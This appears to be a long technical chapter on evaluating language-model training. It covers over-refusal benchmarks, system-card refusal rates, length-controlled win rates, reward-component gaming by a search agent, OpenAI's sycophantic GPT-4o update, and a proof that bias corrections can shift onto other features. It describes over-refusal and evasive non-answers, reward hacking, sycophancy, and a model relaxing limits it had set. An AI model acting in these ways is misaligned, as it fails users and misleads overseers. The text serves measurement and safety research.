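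The prompts in *OR-Bench* (2024) were generated automatically. A language model wrote harmful requests and turned them into requests that only sound harmful, and other models filtered out any that were still dangerous. The benchmark has about 80,000 of these prompts, plus 600 toxic ones to catch models that answer everything. It also counts refusing a borderline request as over-refusal, such as when a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Because models decided which prompts were harmless, some labels are probably wrong, so a team should read a sample of the refused prompts before concluding that its policy over-refuses.

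In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu and colleagues at OpenAI penalized over-refusal in the training reward. They sorted prompts by whether the model should comply, give a hard refusal (a brief apology and a statement that it can't help), or give a soft refusal (a more sympathetic reply, for instance to someone who mentions suicide). They then wrote short propositions about responses, such as "contains judgemental language" or "adds content beyond a brief refusal", and specified which were undesirable or unacceptable for each kind of prompt. A language model estimates whether each proposition is true, and a fitted formula turns the estimates into a reward. The team adds this to the ordinary helpfulness reward during training, so the policy gets a lower reward for refusing a harmless request.

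Mu and colleagues summarised the results with an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of the share of responses that are not unsafe and the share that are not over-refusals. Their method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback. Unlike the share of correct decisions, this score does not depend on the mix of prompts, and it stays closer to the lower of the two shares. In the worked example, the F1 score would fall from 93.4 to 91.5.

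### Paired rates in 2026 system cards

Some developers now publish both rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, gives results for five models. The test prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The harmless prompts all concern sensitive subjects, so models are more likely to refuse them than ordinary requests. Anthropic ran the tests both on the API, which developers use to build the model into their own software, and with the system prompt of its consumer site, claude.ai.

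| Model | Harmless responses to harmful prompts, API | Same, claude.ai | Refusals of harmless prompts, API | Same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not available | 0.03% | Not available |

The system prompt raised both rates for every model that has a claude.ai version. For Fable 5.1, the rate of harmless responses rose by 4.86 points and the over-refusal rate by 0.34. If every error counts equally, that is an improvement when more than about 6.5 per cent of requests are harmful. The true break-even point is probably much lower, because most harmless requests are less sensitive than those in the test and a harmful answer can do more damage than a needless refusal.

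On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 gave harmless responses more often than Opus 5 but refused more than three times as many harmless prompts. Fable 5.1 did better than both models on both rates, so a model can improve on one rate in this test without getting worse on the other. Comparing only Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 would suggest a trade between safety and usefulness.

On the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses less often than Fable 5, and the over-refusal rate could hardly improve because it was already 0.01 per cent. A rate this close to zero can rise if a model starts refusing too much, but it can't fall enough to show whether a less cautious model became more useful.

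Averages over many subjects can also hide a large change in one of them. On the API, Fable 5.1's overall rate differs from Opus 5's by 1.67 points, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to requests about illegal substances. If every policy area has the same number of prompts, Fable 5.1's rate in that area must be more than 13 points lower than Opus 5's. Both rates are therefore worth breaking down by subject.

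The balance between refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones shifted in both directions when Anthropic tested its models as agents. In June, Anthropic reported that on cybersecurity cases in Claude Code, its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the opposite pattern for Opus 5.5, which helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison but refused malicious requests least often.

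These figures can't be used to rank models from different companies, because each developer writes its own prompts and grading rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, groups its tests under "Safe Completions", with separate evaluations for challenging prompts, users under 18 and agents. Even Anthropic's results for the same older model change between system cards, because the company updates its tests. The safest comparison is between models that one developer tested at the same time on the same prompts.

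The rates in the table also exclude blocks by the separate classifiers that can stop a request to the finished product. Anthropic switched these off for the tests and acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless uses. A user could therefore be blocked even though the model refused none of the harmless test prompts on the API. When a request is blocked, an older Claude model answers instead. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported that early testing of the next version, Fable 5.2, produced about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. That figure counts all blocks, without separating needless ones from justified ones. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before.

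A harmlessness rate can fall without the model getting worse. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that some harmlessness measures slipped in the newer card, though most rates remained very high. He suspects that the model is often right and the rubric wrong. This is a commentator's impression, but anyone can check it by reading the failed responses.

Developers also need to remeasure over-refusal whenever they change a model's refusals late in development. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted two models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) declined. Tests on harmful prompts alone can't show whether such an adjustment makes a model refuse harmless requests more often.

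### Partial answers

Refusals are easiest to count when a model either answers or declines. OpenAI has moved away from that choice. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward based on the response rather than the apparent intent of the request. The reward penalises unsafe content by severity and gives credit both for answering directly and for helping in another way, such as suggesting a safer alternative. The model can then provide general information while leaving out details that someone could use to do harm.

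OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with o3, an earlier model it had trained to refuse. It reports that GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts, failed less severely when it did fail, and gave substantially more helpful responses. The gain in helpfulness came from replacing hard refusals with redirections and partial answers. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. However, OpenAI also ran controlled experiments, which favoured the new method.

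A model's refusal rate can fall even as it gives fewer complete answers, because it can give partial answers instead. Suppose a model first answers 850 of 1,000 harmless dual-use prompts in full and refuses 150. After training, it answers 800 in full, gives partial answers to 170 and refuses 30. Over-refusal drops from 15 to 3 per cent if we count only outright refusals, but rises from 15 to 20 per cent if we count every incomplete answer. Neither rate measures how much the partial answers helped, so the team should report all three categories and have judges rate the partial answers for helpfulness.

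The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the wording towards explanations and constructive alternatives. A model could therefore become considerably more useful without any change in its refusal rate.

A response to a harmful prompt can contain a refusal and still do harm. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit request and then gave closely related practical detail. In one case it refused to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. A program that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" would count this as a refusal, while Anthropic's graders marked many such responses as harmful. Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use, so some people would consider them good harm reduction. Recording the refusal and the harmful detail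 separately makes that disagreement visible.

Testing single exchanges can also miss cases where a model refuses at first but complies later. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90 per cent of single harmful requests in the child safety tests, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 84 per cent of longer conversations, plus or minus six points. The two tests use different scenarios and standards, so the difference does not measure a decline over the course of a conversation. But reviewers of the longer conversations across policy areas saw the model sometimes relax a limit it had already set. With the claude.ai system prompt, the model behaved appropriately throughout 100 per cent of the longer child safety conversations.

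### What to record about length

A partial answer often takes more words than a refusal, so a change in the refusal rate also affects average length. Anthropic observed in July 2026 that Opus 5's responses were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. An average over all prompts could easily hide a problem confined to one subject.

The average can even stay the same while nearly every answer gets longer. Take the earlier example, in which refusal of harmless prompts rose from 3 to 15 per cent, and suppose that a refusal takes 20 tokens. If the other answers average 300 tokens before training and 340 afterwards, the overall mean is

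$$\begin{aligned}
\text{before:}\quad & 0.97 \times 300 + 0.03 \times 20 = 291.6 \\
\text{after:}\quad & 0.85 \times 340 + 0.15 \times 20 = 292.0
\end{aligned}$$

Answers have grown by 13 per cent and refusals have multiplied by five, but the mean response length has hardly changed. Plotting refusals separately from answers reveals both changes. Plotting length by type of prompt also helps, since a short factual question and a request for an essay need different amounts of text. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint rules out different prompts as the cause of a change in length.

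Within each type of prompt, the distribution of response lengths matters as well as the average. Besides the longest response, which Liu and colleagues logged, a team might record the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles. If the median stays the same while the 90th percentile doubles, most users will see no difference but some will get much longer answers.

The share of truncated responses should also be plotted separately. Training and testing usually impose a maximum length, and a response that reaches it is cut off. Its logged length is then the limit rather than the length the model would have written, so the average understates any growth beyond the limit. A truncated response to a maths problem may also score zero for correctness only because it ended before the final answer.

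A token limit can make accuracy curves harder to interpret. In the brevity experiments of Li and colleagues, the smaller Qwen model's responses at first averaged close to the 512-token limit, and training on correctness alone made them much shorter. Some of the accuracy gain may have come from finishing answers within the limit rather than from better mathematics. Reporting the share of truncated responses and the accuracy on complete ones would help distinguish the two, but retesting with a higher limit would be more convincing.

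### Win rates at equal length

Longer answers can raise a judge's scores as well as a reward. AlpacaEval, an automated test in which a language model compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, originally gave models higher win rates simply for writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) adjusts for this by estimating what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Umer and colleagues used a length-controlled win rate to check their preference-training runs.

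The adjustment uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. In simplified form, it predicts the probability that the judge prefers the tested model on prompt x:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \gamma_x + \phi\, g(\Delta L)\right)$$

Here σ turns any number into a probability, θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and γ<sub>x</sub> is the prompt's effect on the comparison. ΔL is the difference in length, g limits the influence of extreme differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. After fitting θ, γ<sub>x</sub> and φ to the judge's verdicts, one sets ΔL to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all prompts.

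Suppose that on a typical prompt the quality terms add up to −0.1 and the tested model's extra length contributes +0.6. The predicted win rate is σ(0.5), or about 62 per cent. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.1), or about 48 per cent. The model appears clearly better than the baseline only because its answers are longer.

*RainbowPO* (2024), which used AlpacaEval to compare training methods, reports that adjusting the scores for length raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the adjusted scores rank different models more like people do. It is weaker evidence about small differences between checkpoints of one model, because the model may have learned to exploit the judge in ways other than length.

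The method also needs enough variation in length. If a trained policy always writes 200 tokens more than the baseline, the regression cannot separate the judge's preference for the policy's answers from its preference for their length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that every model must produce some long and some short responses for the estimate to be accurate, and that AlpacaEval does not check this. One proposed remedy is to prompt the model for shorter or longer answers when the variation is missing. But this may introduce another difference, because an answer the model shortens on request could be worse than one it would naturally keep short.

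Adjusting win rates for length also removes credit for extra length that readers find useful, so it makes sense to report both the ordinary and adjusted rates. When only the ordinary rate rises, longer answers explain the gain, and human readers can judge whether the added text was useful.

### Evasion and padding

A model can fail to help without refusing. *XSTest* reports that one version of Llama 2 dismissed questions such as how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful" and didn't answer them. Mu and colleagues' rules include the example "Lets talk about pizza instead!", which changes the subject. A vague answer that recommends consulting an expert can be just as useless. A search for standard refusal phrases would miss these responses, though a careful human or model judge would probably recognise the more obvious cases. Searching for apologies can also miscount helpful replies as refusals,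 since a sympathetic reply to a distressed user may begin with "I'm sorry" and then offer real help.

Models are more likely to give evasive answers if developers penalise refusal phrases to reduce over-refusal. Suppose the refusal rate on harmless prompts falls from 15 to 3 per cent, but judges still find that only 85 per cent of harmless prompts receive a useful answer. Then the model has replaced honest refusals with unhelpful answers on 12 per cent of the prompts. Developers can detect this by measuring the share of harmless prompts that receive a useful answer, regardless of how the model words its responses.

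Length counts can also miss lost content. In a 200-token answer about two medicines, a model could replace a warning about how they interact with an equally long restatement of the user's question. Neither the answer's length nor any length-based adjustment to its win rate would change. If the reward model scored the restatement higher than the warning, the equal-length comparison of Singhal and colleagues would record the change as a gain unrelated to length. To find the omission, a team needs a list of points that a good answer must contain, like the physicians' criteria in HealthBench, and has to compare how many of them the answers include at each checkpoint.

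## Case reports from training teams and a released model

Many of the failures described so far happened in experiments that researchers designed to study them. Li and colleagues, for example, picked auxiliary rewards that were easy to exploit, such as a point for any negative answer. Few developers would add that reward on purpose. Case reports can show whether models also trade one component for another when a team is trying to build something that works. They can also show which measure the team used to detect the problem, which helps other teams decide what to track.

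Case reports can't be used to estimate how often these failures happen, because teams choose which failures to publish and may not notice all of them. The cause is also rarely established. Doing so requires a second training run that differs in only one reward, and few teams repeat a failed run just to explain it.

### A search agent with five rewards

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes in unusual detail a training run that went wrong. The model had 4 billion parameters and answered factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia, reading the passages it found and searching again if necessary.

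At first the only reward was for a correct answer. The agent improved, then levelled off around step 2,000, below a published agent with 3 billion parameters. A correctness reward also could not distinguish an agent that looked up its answers from one that answered from memory and happened to be right as often. Verma wanted an agent that looked things up, because memory fails on unfamiliar facts, and so added four terms for behaviour:

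$$R = F_1 + w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a A$$

F₁ measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, from 0 to 1. G rewards grounding, meaning that the answer's words appear in the passages the agent retrieved. The other three terms penalize the number of searches (C), repeated or near-identical queries (D) and malformed commands to the search tool (A).

Separately from the reward, Verma measured exact match, the share of held-out questions on which the final answer matched the correct one.

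| Step | Training score | Held-out exact match | Grounding | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Improving | "Controlled" |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | About 88% | About 1 |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | "Bad" | "Misleading" | Not given |
| 1,416, with the length limit doubled | Collapsed again | "Bad" | Not given | Not given |

Between steps 500 and 1,000, the agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy while its training score rose. The loss showed up in held-out exact match, but the behavioural measures would have looked fine because most answers were grounded and the agent wasted almost no searches.

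Those good figures may be part of the explanation. An agent that searches only once pays the smallest possible penalty for searching and can't repeat a query. If it copies its answer from whatever passage it finds, it also earns the grounding reward, even when the passage is about the wrong thing. Suppose that searching twice gives an average F₁ of 0.40 and grounding of 0.50, while searching once gives 0.30 and 0.90. With a grounding weight of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.05 per search (both invented, like the scores), the totals are

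$$\begin{aligned}
\text{two searches:}\quad & 0.40 + 0.3 \times 0.50 - 0.10 = 0.45 \\
\text{one search:}\quad & 0.30 + 0.3 \times 0.90 - 0.05 = 0.52
\end{aligned}$$

Training would then favour the single search, although it gives worse answers. The agent would do especially badly on the test questions that need facts from two or more searches. Verma instead describes an agent that learned to search a lot and look busy. That description is hard to reconcile with about one search at step 1,000, and extra searches would have increased the penalties.

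The published figures also don't show whether the policy gave up correctness for other rewards or gamed the correctness reward. A separate plot of F₁, one of the five reward terms, would help distinguish the two. If F₁ fell as the total rose, the policy gave up correctness for behavioural points. If F₁ held steady while exact match fell, the policy may have learned to collect partial credit. In one of the book's sample log entries, an answer beginning "Ouagadougou is the capital" gets an F₁ of 0.31 but an exact match of 0. The timeline of the failed run gives only the total reward, although Verma recommends elsewhere in the book that teams log every term.

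### Whether the weighted sum was to blame

Verma blames the form of the reward. In a plain sum, the behavioural terms count whether or not the answer is right, so a policy can always find some mixture of them that is easier to achieve than a correct answer. On this view, changing the weights only changes which mixture yields the most reward.

Part of the evidence for this is the collapse at step 1,302, when responses grew so long that the length limit cut them off. Verma doubled the limit, but the collapse returned by step 1,416, and the book treats this as proof that the structure of the reward was the root cause. The test is evidence against the length limit as the cause, but it doesn't rule out others, such as the learning rate or the loss of variety in the model's outputs that ended several other runs in the book.

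The text also doesn't match the table. The text presents step 1,302 as the point where reward and accuracy diverged, with reward still climbing. In the table, accuracy is already down at step 1,000, and a sharp increase in length at step 1,302 brought the training score down. These look like two separate events, the first of which fits compensatory gaming well. Compensatory gaming by definition raises the total reward, so it can't be what happened at step 1,302, and the summing of reward components is a less convincing explanation there.

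The claim about weights is too strong as a general rule. Suppose the four behavioural terms together can change the reward by at most 0.2. Then the policy with the highest total reward has an average F₁ at most 0.2 below the best attainable, because the behavioural terms could not make up for a larger loss. Small weights therefore limit the loss in F₁, at least at the optimum. This limit may be weaker during training, since GRPO's standardisation can cancel the effect of a small weight on questions that the model never gets right.

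The remedy in the book is to multiply the behavioural terms by a factor that depends on correctness:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\left(w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a A\right)$$

The factor F₁σ(F₁), which Verma calls a gate, is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F₁ is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A completely wrong answer therefore no longer earns any reward for being grounded. The gate resembles the conditional length rewards that Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped after the gate was added. The method needs a model that is at least partly right fairly often, because otherwise the gate stays at 0 and the model learns nothing from the behavioural terms.

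The gate has a side effect that the book doesn't discuss at length. Three of the four behavioural terms are penalties, and the gate switches those off too when the answer is wrong. An agent with no chance of answering a question correctly can therefore search as many times as it likes without penalty.

Verma tested the design by training further versions, each with one part changed. The version without the gate, which used a plain sum, did not collapse but performed worse. The version trained on F₁ alone, with no behavioural terms, collapsed, and Verma stopped it around step 600. These results make it harder to blame the sum for the collapse, since a run with a plain sum avoided it and it also happened when there was nothing to trade against correctness.

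One possible explanation is a difference in the training algorithm. The later ungated run probably used Clip-Cov, a method that limits the updates that most narrow the model's choices, and the original run probably did not. If so, unstable training may have caused the breakdown at step 1,302, while the sum caused the slower loss of accuracy before it. Another later run gives some support to the argument about weights. It replaced the gate with a constant, which amounts to a plain sum with different weights, and Verma ranks it the worst of the four variants. However, Verma compares the variants only in words and gives no accuracy figures.

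The most useful comparison would have been to remove the behavioural terms one at a time, to find out which of them the model traded accuracy for. Verma started this comparison, but the book labels all three runs as incomplete. The run without the grounding reward ran out of memory around step 618, the run without the search penalty stopped at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not begun. Without these results, the single-search explanation above remains a guess.

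It is also unclear how much the gate improved accuracy. On larger tests, the best gated version averaged 30.8 per cent in one evaluation and 23.1 per cent in another, and Verma has not been able to reconcile the two. The ungated run's 26.8 per cent at step 500 lies between them. If the averages cover comparable questions, stopping that run early might have worked about as well. All of this evidence comes from one author and a handful of runs. The timeline gives no sample size for its exact-match figures, and Verma later found that some early tests were too small to rank checkpoints.

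### Behaviour as an early warning

Later experiments in the book suggest that a model's behaviour can give some warning of a collapse. Verma ran four versions of a method that standardises each reward component separately, and none beat the gated reward. About 15 steps before the reward fell in these failed runs, the number of search-and-read turns per question jumped. The book therefore suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening when the number of turns exceeds 1.5 times its usual level. Verma calls the multiplier a rule of thumb that other teams should tune.

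This alarm would have missed the loss of accuracy at step 1,000, when the agent was making only about one search. An alarm for unusually low search counts might have caught it, but searches can also drop because the agent has become more efficient, and only a measure of correctness can distinguish the two cases.

Verma also built a log that records each response in full, including its queries, the documents it retrieved, its score on every reward component and the type of any error. According to the book, this log would have caught the reward hacking by revealing searches that did not lead to grounded answers. That seems doubtful, because about 88 per cent of answers counted as grounded at step 1,000. The exact-match scores in the log would have been more informative.

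The log did help explain errors. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the agent often found the right evidence but worded its final answer imprecisely. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, it mostly failed to find the evidence. Either problem could lower accuracy, and they need different fixes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's two public accounts describe the rewards and tests but include no curves or scores.

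The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May explains that OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. This update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and data freshness. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

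The reward based on users' clicks was one of these changes. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one.

A small calculation shows how such a reward can weaken the influence of the primary one, as OpenAI believes happened, even if the primary reward itself stays exactly as it was. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.10 lower than an honest one on the primary reward and 0.30 higher on user feedback. When the primary reward is the only one, flattery lowers the total by 0.10. If the developers then give the primary reward a weight of 0.7 and feedback a weight of 0.3, the change is

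$$0.7 \times (-0.10) + 0.3 \times 0.30 = +0.02$$

Flattery now increases the total reward, even though the primary reward still penalises it by the same amount. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the real weights.

Some of the checks before release had little chance of catching the problem. In its A/B tests, OpenAI gives a new model to a small share of users and looks at their clicks, their preferences between answers and how much they use the product. Clicks are the same kind of signal as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win them by flattering people would do well, and they could not independently measure the quality of its answers.

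The offline evaluations had also generally looked good, but they covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not turned any of this into a release test. It also had not explicitly asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results from users and went ahead with the release, a decision it later called wrong.

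OpenAI caught the problem only after two days of public use. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had convinced it that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The case is good evidence that a developer can run many tests and still miss a loss that none of them measures, but it is weaker evidence about the role of the feedback reward. Restoring the old version removed every change at once, so this doesn't show which one was responsible. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and has not published a comparison with a model trained without the feedback reward. It also doesn't report whether the primary reward fell during training. If that reward did discourage sycophancy, plotting it separately might have shown it falling, but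 that is speculation.

The case also does not provide a failure rate. OpenAI counted five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it had no release test for sycophancy, so a milder problem in another update could easily have gone unnoticed.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. In effect, this is a floor of the kind discussed earlier, because popularity with users can no longer make up for bad behaviour. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer early testing to users who want to give feedback, and it promised to list known limitations even for small updates. In the earlier account, it had said it would revise its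 use of feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Tracing a habit to one reward

OpenAI had a chance to identify the reward responsible for a later, sillier problem. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. No evaluation score collapsed and no training metric jumped, but users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had noticed the two words asked colleagues to count them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since that model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

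After GPT-5.4 made the habit of mentioning goblins more obvious, OpenAI looked at where the word "goblin" appeared. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. This alone did not show that a reward was responsible, because the personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which could have led to the mentions by itself.

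The next step was to examine responses from reinforcement learning. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that did not. For each reward k and each task t, this kind of comparison amounts to calculating

$$U_{k,t} = \bar{r}_{k,t}^{\,\text{with}} - \bar{r}_{k,t}^{\,\text{without}}$$

where the two terms are the average rewards for responses with and without the creatures. Using the same task means that a difference in the task can't explain the result. One reward stood out, the one that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It favoured the responses with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

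This is an easy way to find a possible cause, since it needs only saved responses and their separate reward scores, but it shows only a correlation. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the word. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun and scoring the response again would separate the effect of the word from that of the playfulness. The figure of 76.2 per cent measures how consistently the reward favoured creatures, not how strongly.

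The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only with it. OpenAI found that mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It attributes this to training carrying the style over to other conversations, and to some of the resulting text being used to train later models. It found many goblins and gremlins in such training examples for GPT-5.5. A team that evaluates a reward only on the prompts where it applies would miss this spread.

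OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often once the personality was gone, but that would have happened whether the prompt or the reward was responsible. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 despite never having the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. Training a version of the same model without the reward would be a much better test of whether the reward was responsible, but OpenAI has not reported doing so.

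OpenAI doesn't report that any other component fell, so the goblins are not an example of compensatory gaming, but the method would also apply to cases that are. In the search agent's run, one could compare single-search and multiple-search answers to the same question and check which of the five terms favoured the single search. The comparison is easiest when the suspicious feature is a word that a program can count. Sycophancy would be harder to compare, because someone would first have to decide which responses were sycophantic.

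## What tests on fixed responses cannot show

When a reward favours something unwanted, a team can sometimes remove it, as OpenAI did with the reward that favoured goblins. But a team can seldom discard a general reward model just because it favours long answers. More often the team estimates how much the model favours length, subtracts that amount from the reward, and tests the result on saved responses. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that such a test can't establish whether the correction worked. Training on the corrected reward can produce a new fault, and the saved responses may contain no sign of it.

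### Saved responses and the policy's own

The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and responses on which a team tests a reward model. People or other models wrote these responses, often before the policy existed. The policy-induced distribution is the set of responses the trained policy produces. Both can use the same prompts, so the problem comes from fixing the responses rather than the prompts.

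Suppose a reward model gives one point to long answers and one point to answers that sound confident, and neither quality makes an answer better. The audit set has equal numbers of long confident, long hedged, short confident and short hedged answers. The team subtracts the point for length. On the audit set, the corrected reward is unrelated to length and favours confidence as much as before, so the correction seems to have removed one bias without changing anything else.

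What happens in training depends on how the starting model writes. Under the standard objective with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Hedging takes words, so a model's short answers may tend to be confident. The table compares two starting models, one that writes all four kinds of answer equally often and one that writes 45 per cent short confident answers, 45 per cent long hedged ones, and 5 per cent each of short hedged and long confident ones. β is 1 for both.

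| Starting model | Long answers, original reward | Long answers, corrected reward | Confident answers, original reward | Confident answers, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds equally common | 73% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Short answers mostly confident | 56% | 32% | 56% | 73% |

With the second starting model, confident answers become much more common even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed. The reward for length had been making confident answers less common, because this model's long answers were mostly hedged. The audit set is the same for both models, so the team can't use it to determine which row applies to them.

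### What a correction can do

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a correction by comparing two policies trained from the same model, one on the original reward and the other on the corrected reward. They look at the change in true reward, which is what the designers actually value, and in the average of each of the other spurious features. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to the true reward once the other features are held fixed.

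| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | At least one other spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

A contaminated success is easy to mistake for a clean one because the policy is better overall, and the change in another feature is visible only if that feature is measured. "No effect" is a slightly misleading name because the policy may have changed in ways that these averages don't capture. The KL divergence between the two trained policies would show whether it changed at all.

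A team can distinguish two possible causes of overcorrection by applying only part of the correction. If subtracting half the estimated length bias gives a better policy than subtracting nothing, the full correction was too strong. If every partial correction makes the policy worse, the correction is probably removing something useful, such as the detail that longer answers often contain.

The audit set can also affect the outcome of the correction, because the team uses it to estimate the bias. In a simulation with a curved relationship between reward and length, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average of the targeted feature in the audit set. This reversed the sign of the estimated bias and turned a harmful substitution into a contaminated success. A length correction fitted to human preferences may therefore behave differently from one fitted to a model judge's preferences.

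### The impossibility proof

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on the audit set can separate these outcomes in general. The proof is a small construction in which three numbers describe each response. I.e. nothing else about a response matters. Here they are length ℓ, confidence c and quality q, although the original gives them no such names. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model adds up all three:

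$$R = q, \qquad \tilde{R} = \ell + c + q$$

In the audit set, the three features vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Regressing the reward on them gives each a weight of 1. The correction subtracts ℓ from the reward, which leaves c + q.

Suppose the developers know everything about the audit responses, including the true reward of each one. They can compute ranking accuracy, the correlation between the corrected reward and true quality, or any other score on these responses, but none of these scores depends on which starting model they later train.

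The next step is to pick four starting models as the reference policies in the KL penalty. In each model's responses, the three numbers again have mean 0 and variance 1, and confidence is unrelated to quality. The models differ only in how length correlates with confidence ($\rho_c$) and with quality ($\rho_q$).

Training on a reward raises the average of each feature that the reward includes, and also shifts the average of anything correlated with those features. With β equal to 1, the averages after training are

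$$\begin{aligned}
\text{original reward:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[c] = 1 + \rho_c, & \mathbb{E}[q] &= 1 + \rho_q \\
\text{corrected reward:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[c] = 1, & \mathbb{E}[q] &= 1
\end{aligned}$$

The correction therefore changes confidence by $-\rho_c$ and true reward by $-\rho_q$. Four choices of the correlations give four outcomes:

| Starting model | $\rho_c$ | $\rho_q$ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
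|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The proof also works if the 0.25 in row C is replaced with any other value between 0 and 0.5. Setting both correlations to zero gives a fifth starting model with the same audit scores as the other four, and the correction has no effect on it.

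With models B and C, confidence falls, which a developer might welcome if the policy had sounded overconfident. Under the definition, a change in either direction is a shift onto another feature. The proof also holds when $\rho_c$ is −0.5, and confidence then rises, as in the example with short confident answers.

### How far the proof reaches

The theorem shows that a correction that looks good on saved responses can turn out badly, but not how often this happens. Tests on saved responses do carry some information. Wen and colleagues, whose experiment Lamparth and colleagues describe, trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and then optimised a policy against each. They compared each reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark with how well its policy did as measured by the other reward models. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model was used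 only to pick the best of several responses, and 0.61 when it was used to train the policy with PPO. These correlations are high enough to help weed out bad reward models, but far too low to show that a particular correction had no side effects.

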